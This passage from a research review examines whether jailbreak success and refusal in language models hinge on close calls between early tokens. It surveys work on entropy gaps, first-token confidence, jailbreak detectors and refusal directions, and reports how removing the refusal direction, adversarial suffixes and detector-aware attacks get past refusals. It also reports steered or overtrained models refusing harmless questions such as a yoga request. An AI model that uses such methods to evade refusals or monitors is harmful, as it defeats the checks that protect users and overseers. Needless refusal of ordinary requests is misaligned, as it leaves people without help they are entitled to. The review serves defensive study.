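The refusal signal was partly similar in the two models in each pair while they read a harmful prompt. At the first generated token, it stayed strong in the chat model but dropped in the reasoning model. Relative to the signal's average strength, the gap between the two models widened by 189% in the Llama pair, 100% in the larger Qwen pair and 20% in the smaller Qwen pair.

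To test whether the first token affects the outcome, the researchers replaced it with "Safety". The share of harmful answers fell from 49.2% to 20.1% in R1-7B and from 37.4% to 4.5% in R1-8B. Longer safety phrases of up to eight tokens mostly did no better. Adding the refusal direction to the activations at that one step had a similar effect, reducing the shares to 15.0% and 7.4%.

In these cases, a single token shifts the outcome by 29 and 33 percentage points. If "Okay" and "Alright" take nearly all the probability, "Safety" is a very unlikely first word, and the choice between it and a likely token is a confident fork, like the single-letter decisions that Jaipersaud and Creager studied. Near-tie monitoring would flag the step, but only because "Okay" and "Alright" are about equally likely.

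The explanation based on a sudden drop in the refusal signal has some problems. R1-7B, the smaller Qwen model, had by far the smallest widening, yet it gave more harmful answers than R1-8B. The signal also dropped on harmless prompts in R1-8B. The word "Safety" also gives the model a topic to reason about, so it does more than restore a lost signal.

Yang and colleagues also traced how words in the prompt affect the choice between "Okay" and "Sorry". In the reasoning models, the strongest contribution from instruction and formatting words, such as "Write", was 3.3 to 3.5 times the strongest contribution from harmful words. In the chat models, the ratio was 1.9 to 2.2. They conclude that the tendency to start the task overrides attention to its content. The ratios for the two groups are not quite comparable, because the analysis traced what favoured "Okay" over "Sorry" in the reasoning models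 and "Sorry" over "Okay" in the chat models.

### What the first token misses

Even in ordinary chat models, the margin depends on the answer format as well as the subject of the request. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) studied multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. On 154 questions that Llama-3.1-8B usually refused in open form, the probability of opening with "I" was about 0.5 when the prompt contained only the question and its options. Adding an instruction to answer with only a letter, which is common in multiple-choice tests, lowered the probability to about 0.05, a drop of about 3 in log-odds.

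A refusal margin measured with one prompt format may therefore be a poor guide to the margin with another. *My Answer is C* (2024) had already reported that first-token scores on multiple-choice questions often don't match what a model goes on to write, especially on sensitive topics where it is likely to refuse.

The first word is also an imperfect marker of refusal. When Epifantsev and colleagues asked the questions without options, "I" opened 99.5% of Llama-3.1-8B's refusals and 1.7% of its other answers. But there were 32,967 other answers and only 3,713 refusals, so about 13% of the answers that began with "I" weren't refusals. For Qwen3-8B, where the markers were "I" and "As", the same calculation gives about 40%. The researchers identified refusals by phrases such as "I cannot", so some of the match between "I" and refusal comes from the labeling method.

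In other studies, how well a response's opening words distinguish refusals from answers varies. In the audio study, all 300 refusals by one model opened with "I'm" and none of 180 compliant answers began with "I". The researchers still treat the margin as a proxy for behaviour and judge the full answers separately. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) used the probability that Llama-3.2-3B would open with "I can't". About 88% of refusals opened with that phrase, but its probability separated refused from answered prompts with an AUROC of only 0.764. This means that a randomly chosen refused prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen answered one about 76% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

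This is difficult partly because a refusal takes several tokens. In Li and Liu's data, most of the first tokens outside the refusal list came from openings such as "I'm sorry, but", which don't start with a refusal word. The method in *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) compares the growing answer with a list of known refusal openings. A first token such as "I" matches the start of an opening on that list, but the method doesn't confirm a refusal until later tokens match too.

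An answer can also open with a refusal and then comply. When Qi and colleagues made base models start with "I apologize", about 14% of the answers were still harmful, compared with 1–2% after "I apologize, but I cannot". Those models had no safety training, but safety-trained models can also mix refusal and compliance. The GPT-5 answer from Yuan and colleagues, for example, opens with "Sorry" and then offers general help. The opening words alone don't show whether such a reply should count as a refusal. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, had two judge models score the content of each reply, with "partial" as one possible label.

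## Comparisons of confidence in harmful and safe answers

Opening words are an imperfect guide, so some researchers have looked for a more general warning sign in the token scores. They compare how widely a model spreads probability when it writes harmful and safe answers, or when it responds to harmful and harmless prompts. These comparisons are the correlational evidence closest to the near-tie hypothesis, although none of the studies reports the margin between the top two tokens.

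### The entropy gap

*Safety Instincts* used the mean entropy of an answer. For a question q and an answer o of T tokens,

H̄(o | q) = (1/T) Σₜ H(oₜ | q, o₁ … oₜ₋₁)

where H is the entropy over the whole vocabulary at step t. The researchers ran 1,000 jailbreak attempts on four models and compared the safe answers, which were refusals, with the harmful ones.

| Model | Mean entropy, safe | Mean entropy, harmful | Gap | Effect size (Cohen's d) | Estimated chance that a random harmful answer has the higher entropy |
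|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.477 | 1.161 | 0.684 | 1.02 | 76% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.668 | 1.158 | 0.490 | 0.58 | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.911 | 1.413 | 0.502 | 0.94 | 75% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.651 | 1.016 | 0.365 | 0.83 | 72% |

An entropy of 0.477 equals that of an even choice among 1.6 tokens, and 1.161 equals that of an even choice among 3.2. Cohen's d is the gap divided by the typical spread within the two groups. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one, so the effect is large in three of the models and medium in Llama-3.2-3B. The last column converts d into a probability on the assumption that both groups follow bell curves of equal width.

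The gap is much too big to be chance, but the two groups overlap. In a quarter to a third of random pairs of one harmful answer and one refusal, the refusal would have the higher entropy. Entropy levels also differ between models. Refusals by Qwen2.5-3B averaged 0.911, which is closer to the harmful answers of Qwen2.5-7B than to the refusals of Llama-3.1-8B, so no single threshold would suit all four models.

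Mean entropy is averaged over the whole answer, so a harmful answer could open with a near-certain token and still have a high mean because dozens of near-ties between synonyms follow. Sampling may also widen the gap between harmful and safe answers through a selection effect, since unlucky draws at uncertain steps can produce harmful answers.

### Formulaic refusals

A more basic problem with the comparison is that refusals are short and formulaic, while harmful instructions are long and can be worded in many ways. Low entropy may therefore indicate a refusal rather than safety.

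The following calculation uses invented entropies and token counts to show how large this effect could be. Suppose every formulaic token has an entropy of 0.3 and every freely worded token has an entropy of 1.2, whatever the subject.

| Answer | Formulaic tokens | Freely worded tokens | Mean entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 24 | 6 | 0.48 |
| Harmful instructions | 10 | 290 | 1.17 |
| Harmless recipe | 10 | 290 | 1.17 |

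The first two means are almost exactly those of Llama-3.1-8B, although the calculation does not involve harm. The recipe would look as "unsafe" as the harmful instructions.

*Safety Instincts* itself gives formulaic refusals as part of the explanation. It describes a safety-trained model's response to a harmful question as a mixture of learned refusal templates:

P(o | q) ≈ Σᵣ αᵣ · P(o | r)

Here r indexes the templates and αᵣ is the weight of template r. Such a mixture has low entropy because each template leaves few choices open. The paper's second cause is that jailbreaks raise the entropy by setting these practised refusals against unfamiliar harmful text.

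Only the conflict account would support the near-tie hypothesis. It predicts that entropy is highest where the model might still refuse, which should be mostly near the start of an answer. This fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that, after the first few tokens, a harmful answer is about as probable under a chat model as under its base model. But the entropy of harmful answers stays high throughout, which is easier to explain by the freedom to word an answer in many ways than by a conflict that should fade.

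The researchers also sorted tokens by function. Entropy was lowest for words that express refusal or risk, such as "I cannot", "Sorry" and "illegal", higher for general words, and highest for words that signal compliance. Differences in how freely each type of answer can be worded could produce this order, even if the model is no less certain when it complies. The compliance list contains "Sure" and "Certainly" but also "help", "make", "build", "create" and "steps". Several of these are ordinary verbs with close substitutes, and they would probably appear at high-entropy steps in harmless instructions too, while the refusal list includes many fragments of stock phrases.

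Models trained too long on the entropy signal start to refuse some harmless questions, which also fits the objection.

Comparing a model's confidence in its own harmful answers with its confidence in its own harmless, open-ended answers of similar length would settle this, but no published study seems to have done so. For whole answers, the closest evidence is Zhang and colleagues' finding that harmful and harmless dialogues had similar perplexities, but they measured this in a base model, on text that the model hadn't written.

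*When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) dealt with the same confound in a different measurement, testing whether longer refusals get better safety scores from a judge model. It first restricted the comparison to refusals, then paired each harmful prompt with either a terse refusal or a padded one that said nothing more. The same design would work for entropy. If long, individually worded refusals had a mean entropy close to that of harmful answers, the entropy gap between harmful answers and typical refusals would come from the stock wording of those refusals.

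*HARC* (2026) compared internal activations for harmless answers, harmful answers, and refusals. It subtracted the harmless average from the harmful average to get a harmfulness direction, and the harmful average from the refusal average to get a separate refusal direction. The entropy gap corresponds only to the second contrast, because it has no group of harmless answers.

### Confidence in the first token

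This objection applies less to comparisons of jailbreaks with harmless questions, because the model answers both a successful jailbreak and a harmless question. In *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!*, Chen, Xia and colleagues (2025) tested such a comparison at the first token. They defined confidence as the probability of the most likely first token, and expected it to be lower after a jailbreak prompt than after a harmless one.

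They report the results as an AUC (also called AUROC), which here is the chance that a random jailbreak prompt produces lower confidence than a random harmless prompt, with ties counted as half. The expected order is reversed when the AUC is below 0.5, so an AUC of 0.17 means that the jailbreak prompt produced the higher confidence in about 83% of pairs.

The table gives the AUC of plain first-token confidence for six chat models under four attacks. The first three attacks search automatically for a prompt that works.

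| Model | AutoDAN | GCG | MAC | Cipher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.05 | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| Guanaco-7B | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.49 |
| Guanaco-13B | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.14 | 0.47 |

The expected pattern holds for Llama 2 under every attack but fails in nine of 16 cases for the other two families. Some of the failures are extreme. For Vicuna-13B under AutoDAN, jailbreak prompts produced more confidence than harmless prompts in 95% of pairs.

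This strong reversal isn't consistent even within one model. For Vicuna-7B, the warning sign is low confidence under Cipher but high confidence under AutoDAN, so a detector can't simply flag high confidence.

The reversals may occur because many automated attacks are designed to elicit a particular compliant opening, and a successful attack can make that opening very probable. The harmful answer then starts with a more confident choice than many harmless answers do, which is the opposite of what the near-tie hypothesis predicts.

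The good results for Llama 2 don't show near-ties either, because AUC compares ranks and says nothing about levels. If the likeliest token has a probability p above one half, the runner-up has at most 1 − p, so at temperature 1

top-two margin ≥ log [p / (1 − p)]

Chen and colleagues give an example from Llama-2-7B in which the confidence was 0.9999777 for a harmless prompt and 0.9999807 for a jailbreak, so both margins are above 10. A detector can separate such prompts by tiny differences in confidence even though neither answer begins near a tie.

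The researchers offer several explanations for lower confidence after jailbreaks, two of which have quite different implications. One is that safety training keeps some probability on refusal words even when the attack succeeds. If enough remains there, refusing and complying are nearly tied. The other is that jailbreak prompts are unlike the training data, and the model spreads probability more widely after any strange prompt. The refusal margin could distinguish these explanations, which first-token confidence can't do.

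### What temperature scaling changes

Chen and colleagues divided the logits by a temperature chosen on training data before calculating the confidence scores in the table. This scaling can change which of two prompts has the higher confidence score, as their invented example shows.

| Prompt | Logits of the top three tokens | Top-two margin | Confidence at T = 1 | Confidence at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
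| A | 10, 9, 1 | 1 | 73% | 62% |
| B | 10, 8, 8 | 2 | 79% | 58% |

At T = 1, B has the higher confidence. At T = 2, B's two runners-up together gain more probability than A's single runner-up, and A has the higher confidence. The order also switched for the real pair from Llama-2-7B, at T = 1.25.

Temperature can't change the order of the top-two margins in this way, because it divides them all by the same number. In the example, the ranking by confidence agrees with the ranking by margin at T = 1 and contradicts it at T = 2. Raising the temperature makes the confidence score depend more on how many alternatives there are and less on how close the nearest one is. So when a higher temperature improves detection, that is evidence about the spread of probability rather than about near-ties.

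Temperature scaling alone did little for the worst case, raising the AUC for Vicuna-7B under AutoDAN from 0.16 to 0.17. Putting a short instruction such as "You are a good Assistant" before the prompt raised it to 0.79, and using both changes raised it to 0.80. For Vicuna-13B, the AUC was 0.05 with temperature scaling alone and 0.94 with both changes.

Chen and colleagues attribute this to the instruction raising confidence on harmless prompts while having little effect on jailbreaks, which already take up most of the model's attention. The modified score may work well as a detector against attackers who don't know about it, but its AUC on Vicuna-7B fell to 0.48 against an attack designed with full knowledge of the model and the detector. The score is weak evidence about near-ties because it measures how the model reacts to an added instruction, not how close the original answer came to starting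 differently.

### Scores from the first five tokens

Candogan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models*, used far more of the probability distribution. They recorded the negative log-probabilities of the 50 most likely candidates for each of the first five tokens of an answer, then trained a support vector machine on these 250 numbers. A support vector machine is a standard classifier that learns a boundary between two labelled groups.

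This study comes closest to comparing harmful with harmless answers, at least for their openings. Every jailbreak prompt in the data had produced an answer that a safety classifier judged harmful, so refusals don't explain the difference. The harmless prompts came from AlpacaEval, a set of varied instructions such as requests for recipes, and from a set of factual questions.

| Model | Successful jailbreaks detected | False alarms, AlpacaEval | False alarms, factual questions |
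|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 99.8% | 0.25% | 0% |
| Vicuna-13B | 93.7% | 12.5% | 11.7% |

For OpenAI's models, the researchers could get only the five most likely tokens at each position, so they used 25 positions instead of five. On GPT-4, they detected 85% of jailbreaks with 9.5% false alarms, but that test had just 40 jailbreak prompts. On GPT-4o-mini, they used 500 jailbreak prompts and detected 91%, with 13% false alarms.

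The early token scores therefore carry information about the kind of prompt, but it is less clear that near-ties contribute much of it. The features include the top-two margin implicitly, as the difference between the first two scores at each position. But detection on Vicuna was considerably worse with fewer than 20 candidates per position, so much of the useful information must come from candidates ranked below the top two.

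Candogan and colleagues also plotted the entropy of the first token for 1,000 harmless and jailbreak prompts and found that it was higher after jailbreaks. The model usually had one or two likely first tokens after a harmless prompt and more after a jailbreak. But higher entropy alone doesn't show that the top two tokens were closer in probability.

The classifier might only have learned to recognise compliant openings such as "Sure, here is", so the researchers asked Vicuna to begin its harmless answers with those words. Vicuna did so 96.5% of the time, and false alarms fell from 11.8% to 0.5%, so the words themselves evidently didn't trigger the classifier. The prescribed opening moved harmless answers further from the jailbreak pattern. This would also be expected if the formulaic-refusal objection were correct, because a script reduces uncertainty whether the model refuses or complies.

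If harmful answers had a characteristic pattern of confidence, a classifier trained on one attack should recognise others. The tests on Vicuna show otherwise.

| Attack used for training | GCG detected | AutoDAN detected | PAIR detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 98% | 0% | 5% |
| AutoDAN | 0% | 98.5% | 0% |
| PAIR | 34% | 13% | 83% |

Detection carried over mainly between attacks of the same family. A classifier trained on PAIR caught 84% of prompts from PAP, another attack that uses a language model to write its prompts. The failure to transfer between GCG and AutoDAN, like the mixed AUCs in Chen and colleagues' study, suggests that different jailbreaks change the early scores in different ways. On Vicuna, the classifier wrongly flagged 67.6% of harmless coding prompts. Adding 200 such prompts to its training data reduced the rate to 8.6%. On Llama 2, the rate was 0.2% without this addition.

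In one experiment that points the other way, researchers searched for jailbreaks for Llama 2 that kept early token scores close to those of harmless answers. They found none within 500 steps, although the ordinary attack usually succeeded within 20 to 300 steps. They suggest that a harmful answer is inherently unnatural for the model. This may be true of Llama 2, but they tested only one search method on one strongly safety-trained model, and finding a jailbreak is harder when the search must also keep the scores close.

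### Entropy in the intermediate layers

Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026), in *What Intermediate Layers Know*, looked for an uncertainty signal before the answer begins. They used the logit lens, which converts an intermediate layer's activations directly into token scores, skipping the remaining layers. This gives an entropy for each prompt token at each layer.

The study covers Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-7b. It compares equal numbers of harmful prompts from three standard collections and harmless prompts from two others. The average entropy of a prompt did not reliably distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. On one pair of collections, at a layer about 69% of the way through the network, its AUC was 0.89 for Qwen but only 0.67 for Llama and 0.62 for Gemma.

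The direction in which entropy changed along the prompt was a better indicator of harmful prompts. Monotonicity is the share of steps between tokens at which entropy moves in the direction typical of harmful prompts. At the same depth, its AUC averaged 0.94 for Llama and Qwen and 0.76 for Gemma. A rank correlation between entropy and position (Kendall's τ) averaged 0.75 to 0.80. The typical direction was downward in Llama and Qwen but upward in Gemma, so harmful prompts don't make all of these models less certain.

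For Gemma, the rank correlation dropped from 0.80 at the intermediate layer to 0.46 at the final layer. The final layer produces the logits that determine the top-two margin, so a signal that disappears before that layer can't show up as a near-tie in the output.

The most informative test used harmless prompts from JailbreakBench that are deliberately similar to harmful requests. Average AUCs for monotonicity fell to 0.35 for Llama and Qwen and 0.44 for Gemma. An AUC below 0.5 means that the harmless prompts showed the supposedly harmful pattern more strongly than the harmful ones did. Nikolenko and colleagues conclude that the signal reflects how a prompt is composed rather than whether its meaning is harmful.

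Safety training can't be the only source of the signal either, because the Llama and Gemma versions in the study are base models, which were not trained to refuse.

### From prompts to answers

Detecting a jailbreak prompt differs from predicting a harmful answer, because a model may refuse a jailbreak or answer a harmful request that doesn't contain one. Nikolenko and colleagues didn't check how the models responded to their prompts. Candogan and colleagues did, but kept only the jailbreaks that had worked. Neither study can therefore show whether early token scores distinguish successful jailbreaks from failed ones, as a predictor of harmful answers would have to.

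Most of the evidence also comes from old or small models. Llama 2, Vicuna and Guanaco date from 2023, and the models in *Safety Instincts* have eight billion parameters or fewer. Nikolenko and colleagues used somewhat newer models of similar size. Nobody seems to have replicated the entropy gap or the first-token result on a leading 2026 model. First-token confidence may mean little for reasoning models anyway, because an even split between "Okay" and "Alright" as the first word lowers it on harmless and harmful requests alike.

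Detecting jailbreak prompts, even perfectly, would not test the near-tie hypothesis. Suppose someone samples 100 answers to the same jailbreak prompt, and 30 are harmful. The model computes the same first-token logits for all 100, apart from rounding, so first-token confidence is identical for the harmful and safe answers, and its AUC within that prompt is exactly 0.5. The difference between the harmful and safe answers comes either from which first token was sampled or from something later in the answer.

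## Refusal signals during an answer and inside the network

Some researchers follow the refusal margin through the whole answer to see how harmful answers come to differ from safe ones after the first token. Others read the network's internal activations, which form before any token appears. The activations matter for the near-tie hypothesis because they may already determine whether the model refuses. If they do, a near-tie at the opening would be a symptom of that internal state, and the choice of token would have little effect.

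### A refusal margin at every token

In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, Park, Park and colleagues (2026) tracked the margin with a method they call Temporal Logit Observability, which needs no training and uses only logits.

1. The researchers fix two word lists. The refusal list has 26 entries, such as "I can't", "Sorry", "policy" and "illegal". The compliance list has 21, such as "Sure", "Step 1" and "Next". They split the entries into tokens, which gives about 50 tokens per list for Llama.
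2. At each step t, they average the ten highest logits within each list.
3. They subtract one average from the other. With the sign that favours refusing as positive, the reverse of theirs, the margin is Mₜ = (refusal average) − (compliance average).
4. They record the first step at which Mₜ is above zero, meaning that refusal leads. Answers in which refusal never leads share the latest rank.

They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B against three kinds of jailbreak: a multi-turn conversation, an automatically optimised suffix and a fictional template. They tried 60 harmful requests with each of the 12 combinations of model and jailbreak, which gave 720 answers. They used greedy decoding, so random sampling can't explain the results. A safety classifier judged 285 of the answers (39.6%) harmful.

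The table shows how well three scores separated harmful answers from safe ones.

| Answers | Harmful answers | AUC, mean margin over first five tokens | AUC, first step where refusal leads | AUC, refusal keywords |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 720 pooled | 285 | 0.771 | 0.784 | 0.748 |
| Average of the 12 combinations | – | 0.717 | 0.679 | 0.702 |
| Llama, suffix | 5 of 60 | 0.964 | 0.987 | 0.855 |
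| Gemma, multi-turn | 11 of 60 | 0.696 | 0.528 | 0.510 |
| Qwen, suffix | 46 of 60 | 0.550 | 0.519 | 0.540 |

In the pooled data, the outcome can be partly predicted within five tokens. The margin before the first token gave an AUC of only 0.680, so the next few tokens add information. Because decoding was greedy, the prompt had already determined the outcome before the model generated any of these tokens.

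The pooled figures make the method look better than it is, because a score can do well on them just by distinguishing a resistant model from a vulnerable one. When each combination of model and attack was evaluated separately, the score based on the step where refusal first leads did slightly worse on average than a search for refusal keywords. The near-perfect result for Llama is based on five harmful answers. All three scores were close to chance on Qwen under the suffix attack.

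### Why the averaged margin can't show near-ties

Averaging the logits of ten refusal tokens can hide one that the model is very likely to choose. Suppose "Sorry" has a logit of 15, the next nine refusal tokens average 2, and the ten best compliance tokens average 4. The refusal average is then 3.3 and the margin is −0.7, which favours complying. But if no other token has a logit close to 15, the model will almost certainly write "Sorry".

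Something like this seems to happen in the data. Before the first token, the average margin favoured complying in all 12 combinations, by between 0.6 and 12 logits. Yet Llama refused or otherwise gave a safe answer to 57 of the 60 multi-turn attacks, where its average margin was −1.45. The opposite mismatch occurred in one answer from Mistral, which stayed harmful even though the margin began to favour refusal at token 42.

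The margin's zero point also depends on which words are in the lists. Park and colleagues tried five versions of the lists for Llama under the multi-turn attack. The average margin before the first token ranged from −4.0 to +2.6, while the margin's AUC stayed between 0.96 and 0.97. The margin can therefore rank answers by risk, but a value of zero doesn't mark a tie between refusing and complying.

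It is even further from a top-two margin. In a check on Llama, only 2–3% of the 51 refusal tokens (one or two tokens) were among the model's 20 most likely candidates at a typical step, so most of the logits in the average belong to tokens the model had almost no chance of writing. When the researchers recomputed the margin using only the top 20 candidates, its correlation with the full version was close to zero.

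In another check, on 60 Llama answers, entropy had an AUC of 0.898, almost as high as the margin's 0.932. Part of the signal may therefore come from the formulaic wording of refusals.

### The refusal direction

At every layer, a model represents each token as a long list of numbers, its activations. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* looked for a pattern in these numbers that controls refusal. The researchers ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through each model and subtracted the average activations:

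r = mean(h | harmful) − mean(h | harmless)

Here h is the activation vector at a given layer and token position after the instruction. This gives one candidate direction for each layer and position. The researchers kept the candidate that best controlled refusal on a separate set of prompts while changing little else.

They then tested it in 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They removed the direction by setting the activations' component along r to zero at every layer and token. The models then stopped refusing many harmful requests. On 159 such requests, the share of harmful answers rose from 7–10% to 78–84% in three Qwen models. In three Llama 2 models, it rose from almost zero to 4–23% with their standard system prompt, and reached 61–80% without the prompt. Scores on general knowledge and mathematics hardly changed.

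Adding r to the activations made the models refuse harmless requests. When asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that the information could be dangerous.

These experiments show that the direction affects refusal, but not that it is independent of the opening token. The researchers scored each candidate direction by how much it changed the odds of a refusal word as the first token. They excluded the last fifth of the layers, where a direction might simply block words such as "I". But they also dropped harmful prompts from their test and validation sets when the first-token odds didn't favour refusing, which removed some of the borderline requests where near-ties would matter most.

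It is also unclear how far the direction represents refusal rather than harm or danger, because it comes from comparing harmful with harmless prompts. Epifantsev and colleagues reduced this problem by comparing prompts the model refused with prompts it didn't refuse. They found that adding or removing their direction also changed refusals as expected.

Later work found more than one direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals for safety, lack of ability and unclear requests. The directions differed, but steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes earlier experiments that separated a harmfulness direction from a refusal direction. In those experiments,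 a jailbroken model could still represent a request as harmful while complying with it.

### How closely the output follows the internal signal

If the output margin measures the same thing as the refusal direction, the two should rise and fall together. Park and colleagues tested this by computing a harmful-minus-harmless direction halfway through each network and measuring how far the activations pointed along it during the first few steps. They also trained a simple classifier to predict the outcome from the activations.

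| Model | Correlation between margin and direction (multi-turn, suffix, template) | AUC, margin at first token | AUC, classifier on activations at first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.70, 0.78, 0.79 | 0.853 | 0.866 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.21, 0.38, 0.30 | 0.739 | 0.782 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.17, 0.46, 0.14 | 0.648 | 0.693 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.33, 0.31, −0.17 | 0.556 | 0.717 |

The correlation has the expected sign in 10 of the 12 combinations, and the two exceptions are among the three combinations for Qwen. It is strong on Llama and weak to moderate on Gemma and Mistral.

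Qwen is the most informative case because its margin at the first token barely predicts the outcome, while a classifier using its activations at the same step predicts it fairly well. So the model's state can contain information about whether it will comply that a fixed list of English refusal words misses. The comparison slightly favours the classifier, since only the classifier learned from labelled examples.

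On Llama, the margin usually moved one step before the activations did. Park and colleagues suggest that the token just written feeds back into the next step's activations. If so, a token both reflects the current internal state and helps set the next one. This is only a correlation, and it appeared clearly in one model.

### Where the signal forms

Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work*, described three stages by which a chat model's layers turn a prompt into an answer or a refusal. After the first few layers, simple classifiers trained on the activations at the last prompt token distinguished harmful prompts from ordinary ones with over 95% accuracy. This worked in base models too, so models learn the distinction before safety training. In the middle layers of chat models, the activations translated into broadly positive or negative words. In the last layers,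 these became the opening words of an answer or a refusal.

Jailbreak prompts remained easy to identify in the early layers, but the middle layers gave a mixture of positive and negative words. Replacing the activations at layer 23 of a Llama 2 model with those from a harmless request moved the later layers towards an agreeable opening.

The high early accuracy may partly reflect the prompts' style. The harmful prompts came from published test sets, while GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus wrote the ordinary ones, so a classifier could learn that difference in style instead of harmfulness. The replacement experiment is stronger evidence because it measures the effect of changing the activations.

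The work on the refusal direction includes a similar observation. Adding one adversarial suffix to 128 harmful requests lowered the refusal signal in a 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen model to about the level of harmless requests, while a random suffix of the same length left it high. The signal was measured at the last prompt token, so the attack had suppressed it before the model wrote anything. The result covers only this suffix and this model.

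### Small changes that restore refusal

Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, asked how much of a jailbroken model's internal state has to change before it refuses again. They paired requests that the model refused with jailbreak versions that worked. They used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break activations into thousands of features, many of which people can interpret.

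Their method changes one feature at one token of the jailbreak prompt, giving it the value it has in the refused prompt. It chooses the change that should bring the first-token probabilities closest to those of the refused prompt. It then recalculates and repeats, up to 20 times.

On Llama-3.1-8B, it took an average of six to eight changes in an early layer to bring back the refusal's first token. Gemma-3-27B needed about nine, Qwen3-8B about ten and Gemma-2-2B about twelve, all at later points in the network. Two older methods usually failed even after 20 changes.

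The location of the changes fits the idea that the signal moves towards the end of the prompt. The method mostly selected tokens in the user's request in early layers, then punctuation and the fixed formatting tokens that follow the request in middle layers. Taking replacement values from randomly paired tokens in the two prompts worked about as well as pairing the tokens by position, perhaps because most tokens in a refused request carry a similar signal.

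Kumar and Ahuja used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D, to measure the gap between the first-token probabilities under the refused prompt and under the jailbreak prompt. If one opening token has almost all the probability under the refused prompt, its probability under the jailbreak prompt is about exp(−D), which gives a rough idea of how far the choice is from a tie.

| Changes made at layer 3 | Divergence D | Approximate probability of the refusal opening | Does the model open with the refusal token? |
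|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.03 | 2% | No |
| 2 | 2.71 | 7% | No |
| 3 | 0.99 | 37% | No |
| 4 | 0.77 | 46% | No |
| 5 | 0.40 | 67% | Yes |

Even after the first change, the refusal opening had a probability of only about 2%. In the two-token case, that is a refusal margin of about −4, so the harmful answer didn't begin near a tie between refusing and complying. The model came close to a tie only on the way back to refusal, when the margin had to cross zero. This is a single example, and the probabilities are approximate.

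Matching the first token doesn't always restore a refusal. In 10.0% of eligible pairs for Llama and 5.5% for Gemma-2, the refused prompt and the successful jailbreak already produced the same first word. The method has almost nothing to correct in these pairs because the first-token probabilities already agree. In one pair, the jailbroken answer began with "I cannot fulfill your request" but then gave the harmful content. In another, the refusal began with the pronoun "I" and the harmful answer with the Roman numeral "I" at the start of a list.

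Kumar and Ahuja therefore had a classifier judge Llama's complete answers to 50 prompts. Their method still left fewer harmful answers than the two older methods at every layer they tested.

### When reasoning models settle on refusing

A reasoning model's chain of thought should give it time to reconsider. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) tested how often four models (Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B) reconsider, using 2,500 harmful prompts and several thousand harmless ones that resemble harmful requests.

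They trained a linear classifier on the activations at the first token of the reasoning to predict whether the final answer would be a refusal, and its AUC was between 0.84 and 0.95. A classifier given only the text of that token did little better than chance, with an AUC of 0.50 to 0.60 across all prompts. This fits the earlier finding by Yang and colleagues that reasoning models tend to open with "Okay" or "Alright" regardless of what follows. The signal was weak through most of the prompt and rose sharply near the end, so it formed before the model wrote its first token.

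A predictable outcome isn't necessarily a settled one, however. Let p be the chance that the model refuses a given prompt. The total variance of the outcome then splits into two parts:

Var(outcome) = Var(p) + E[p(1 − p)]

Var(p) measures how much the chance of refusal varies between prompts, and E[p(1 − p)] measures how much answers to the same prompt vary. Only the second part can come from random token choices. Those choices account for 4% of the variance if half the prompts have a 99% chance of refusal and half have a 1% chance, and for all of it if every prompt has a 50% chance. A classifier that reads activations before the model samples any tokens can predict only differences between prompts.

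Another experiment by Ri and colleagues measured variation between answers more directly. They sampled eight reasoning traces per prompt, cut each one at several points, and sampled eight final answers from each cut. They then averaged 4q(1 − q), where q is the share of refusals among the eight answers. If refusal were a coin flip at every cut, the expected average would be 0.875. The measured average was below 0.2 after 20% of the trace and fell further later in the trace.

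So by that point the outcome is usually stable. But an average of 0.2 could mean that about 6% of answers from every cut go the other way, or that 23% of cuts are still coin flips and the rest are completely settled. The second case would leave a sizeable group of prompts where one token might matter. The average also leaves out choices in the first fifth of the trace, which can be hundreds of tokens long.

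The researchers next looked for sentences where the reasoning shifted, for example from leaning towards refusal to leaning towards compliance. These shifts appeared in 15–34% of traces. The researchers sampled 100 final answers from just before each shift and 100 from just after. Between 71% and 92% of the shifts had no statistically significant effect, and about three-quarters happened when at least 95% of the answers already agreed.

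The other 8–29% shifted the outcome, nearly always in the direction the text suggested. These are forks at the level of passages rather than tokens. The study didn't record token margins, so we don't know whether they began at near-ties.

Turning reasoning on also changed the majority outcome for 3–30% of prompts, depending on the model and the type of prompt. No model improved on both harmful and harmless requests, and three of the four complied more often with both.

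### A refusal signal that collapses

In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a linear classifier on 256 examples to distinguish refused prompts from answered ones, then applied it to the activations at every token. In models with weak safety training, the predicted chance of refusal rose during the reasoning and stayed high, then dropped abruptly at the last few tokens before the answer. Phi-4-Reasoning and Qwen3-Thinking, which resist attacks better, showed little or no drop.

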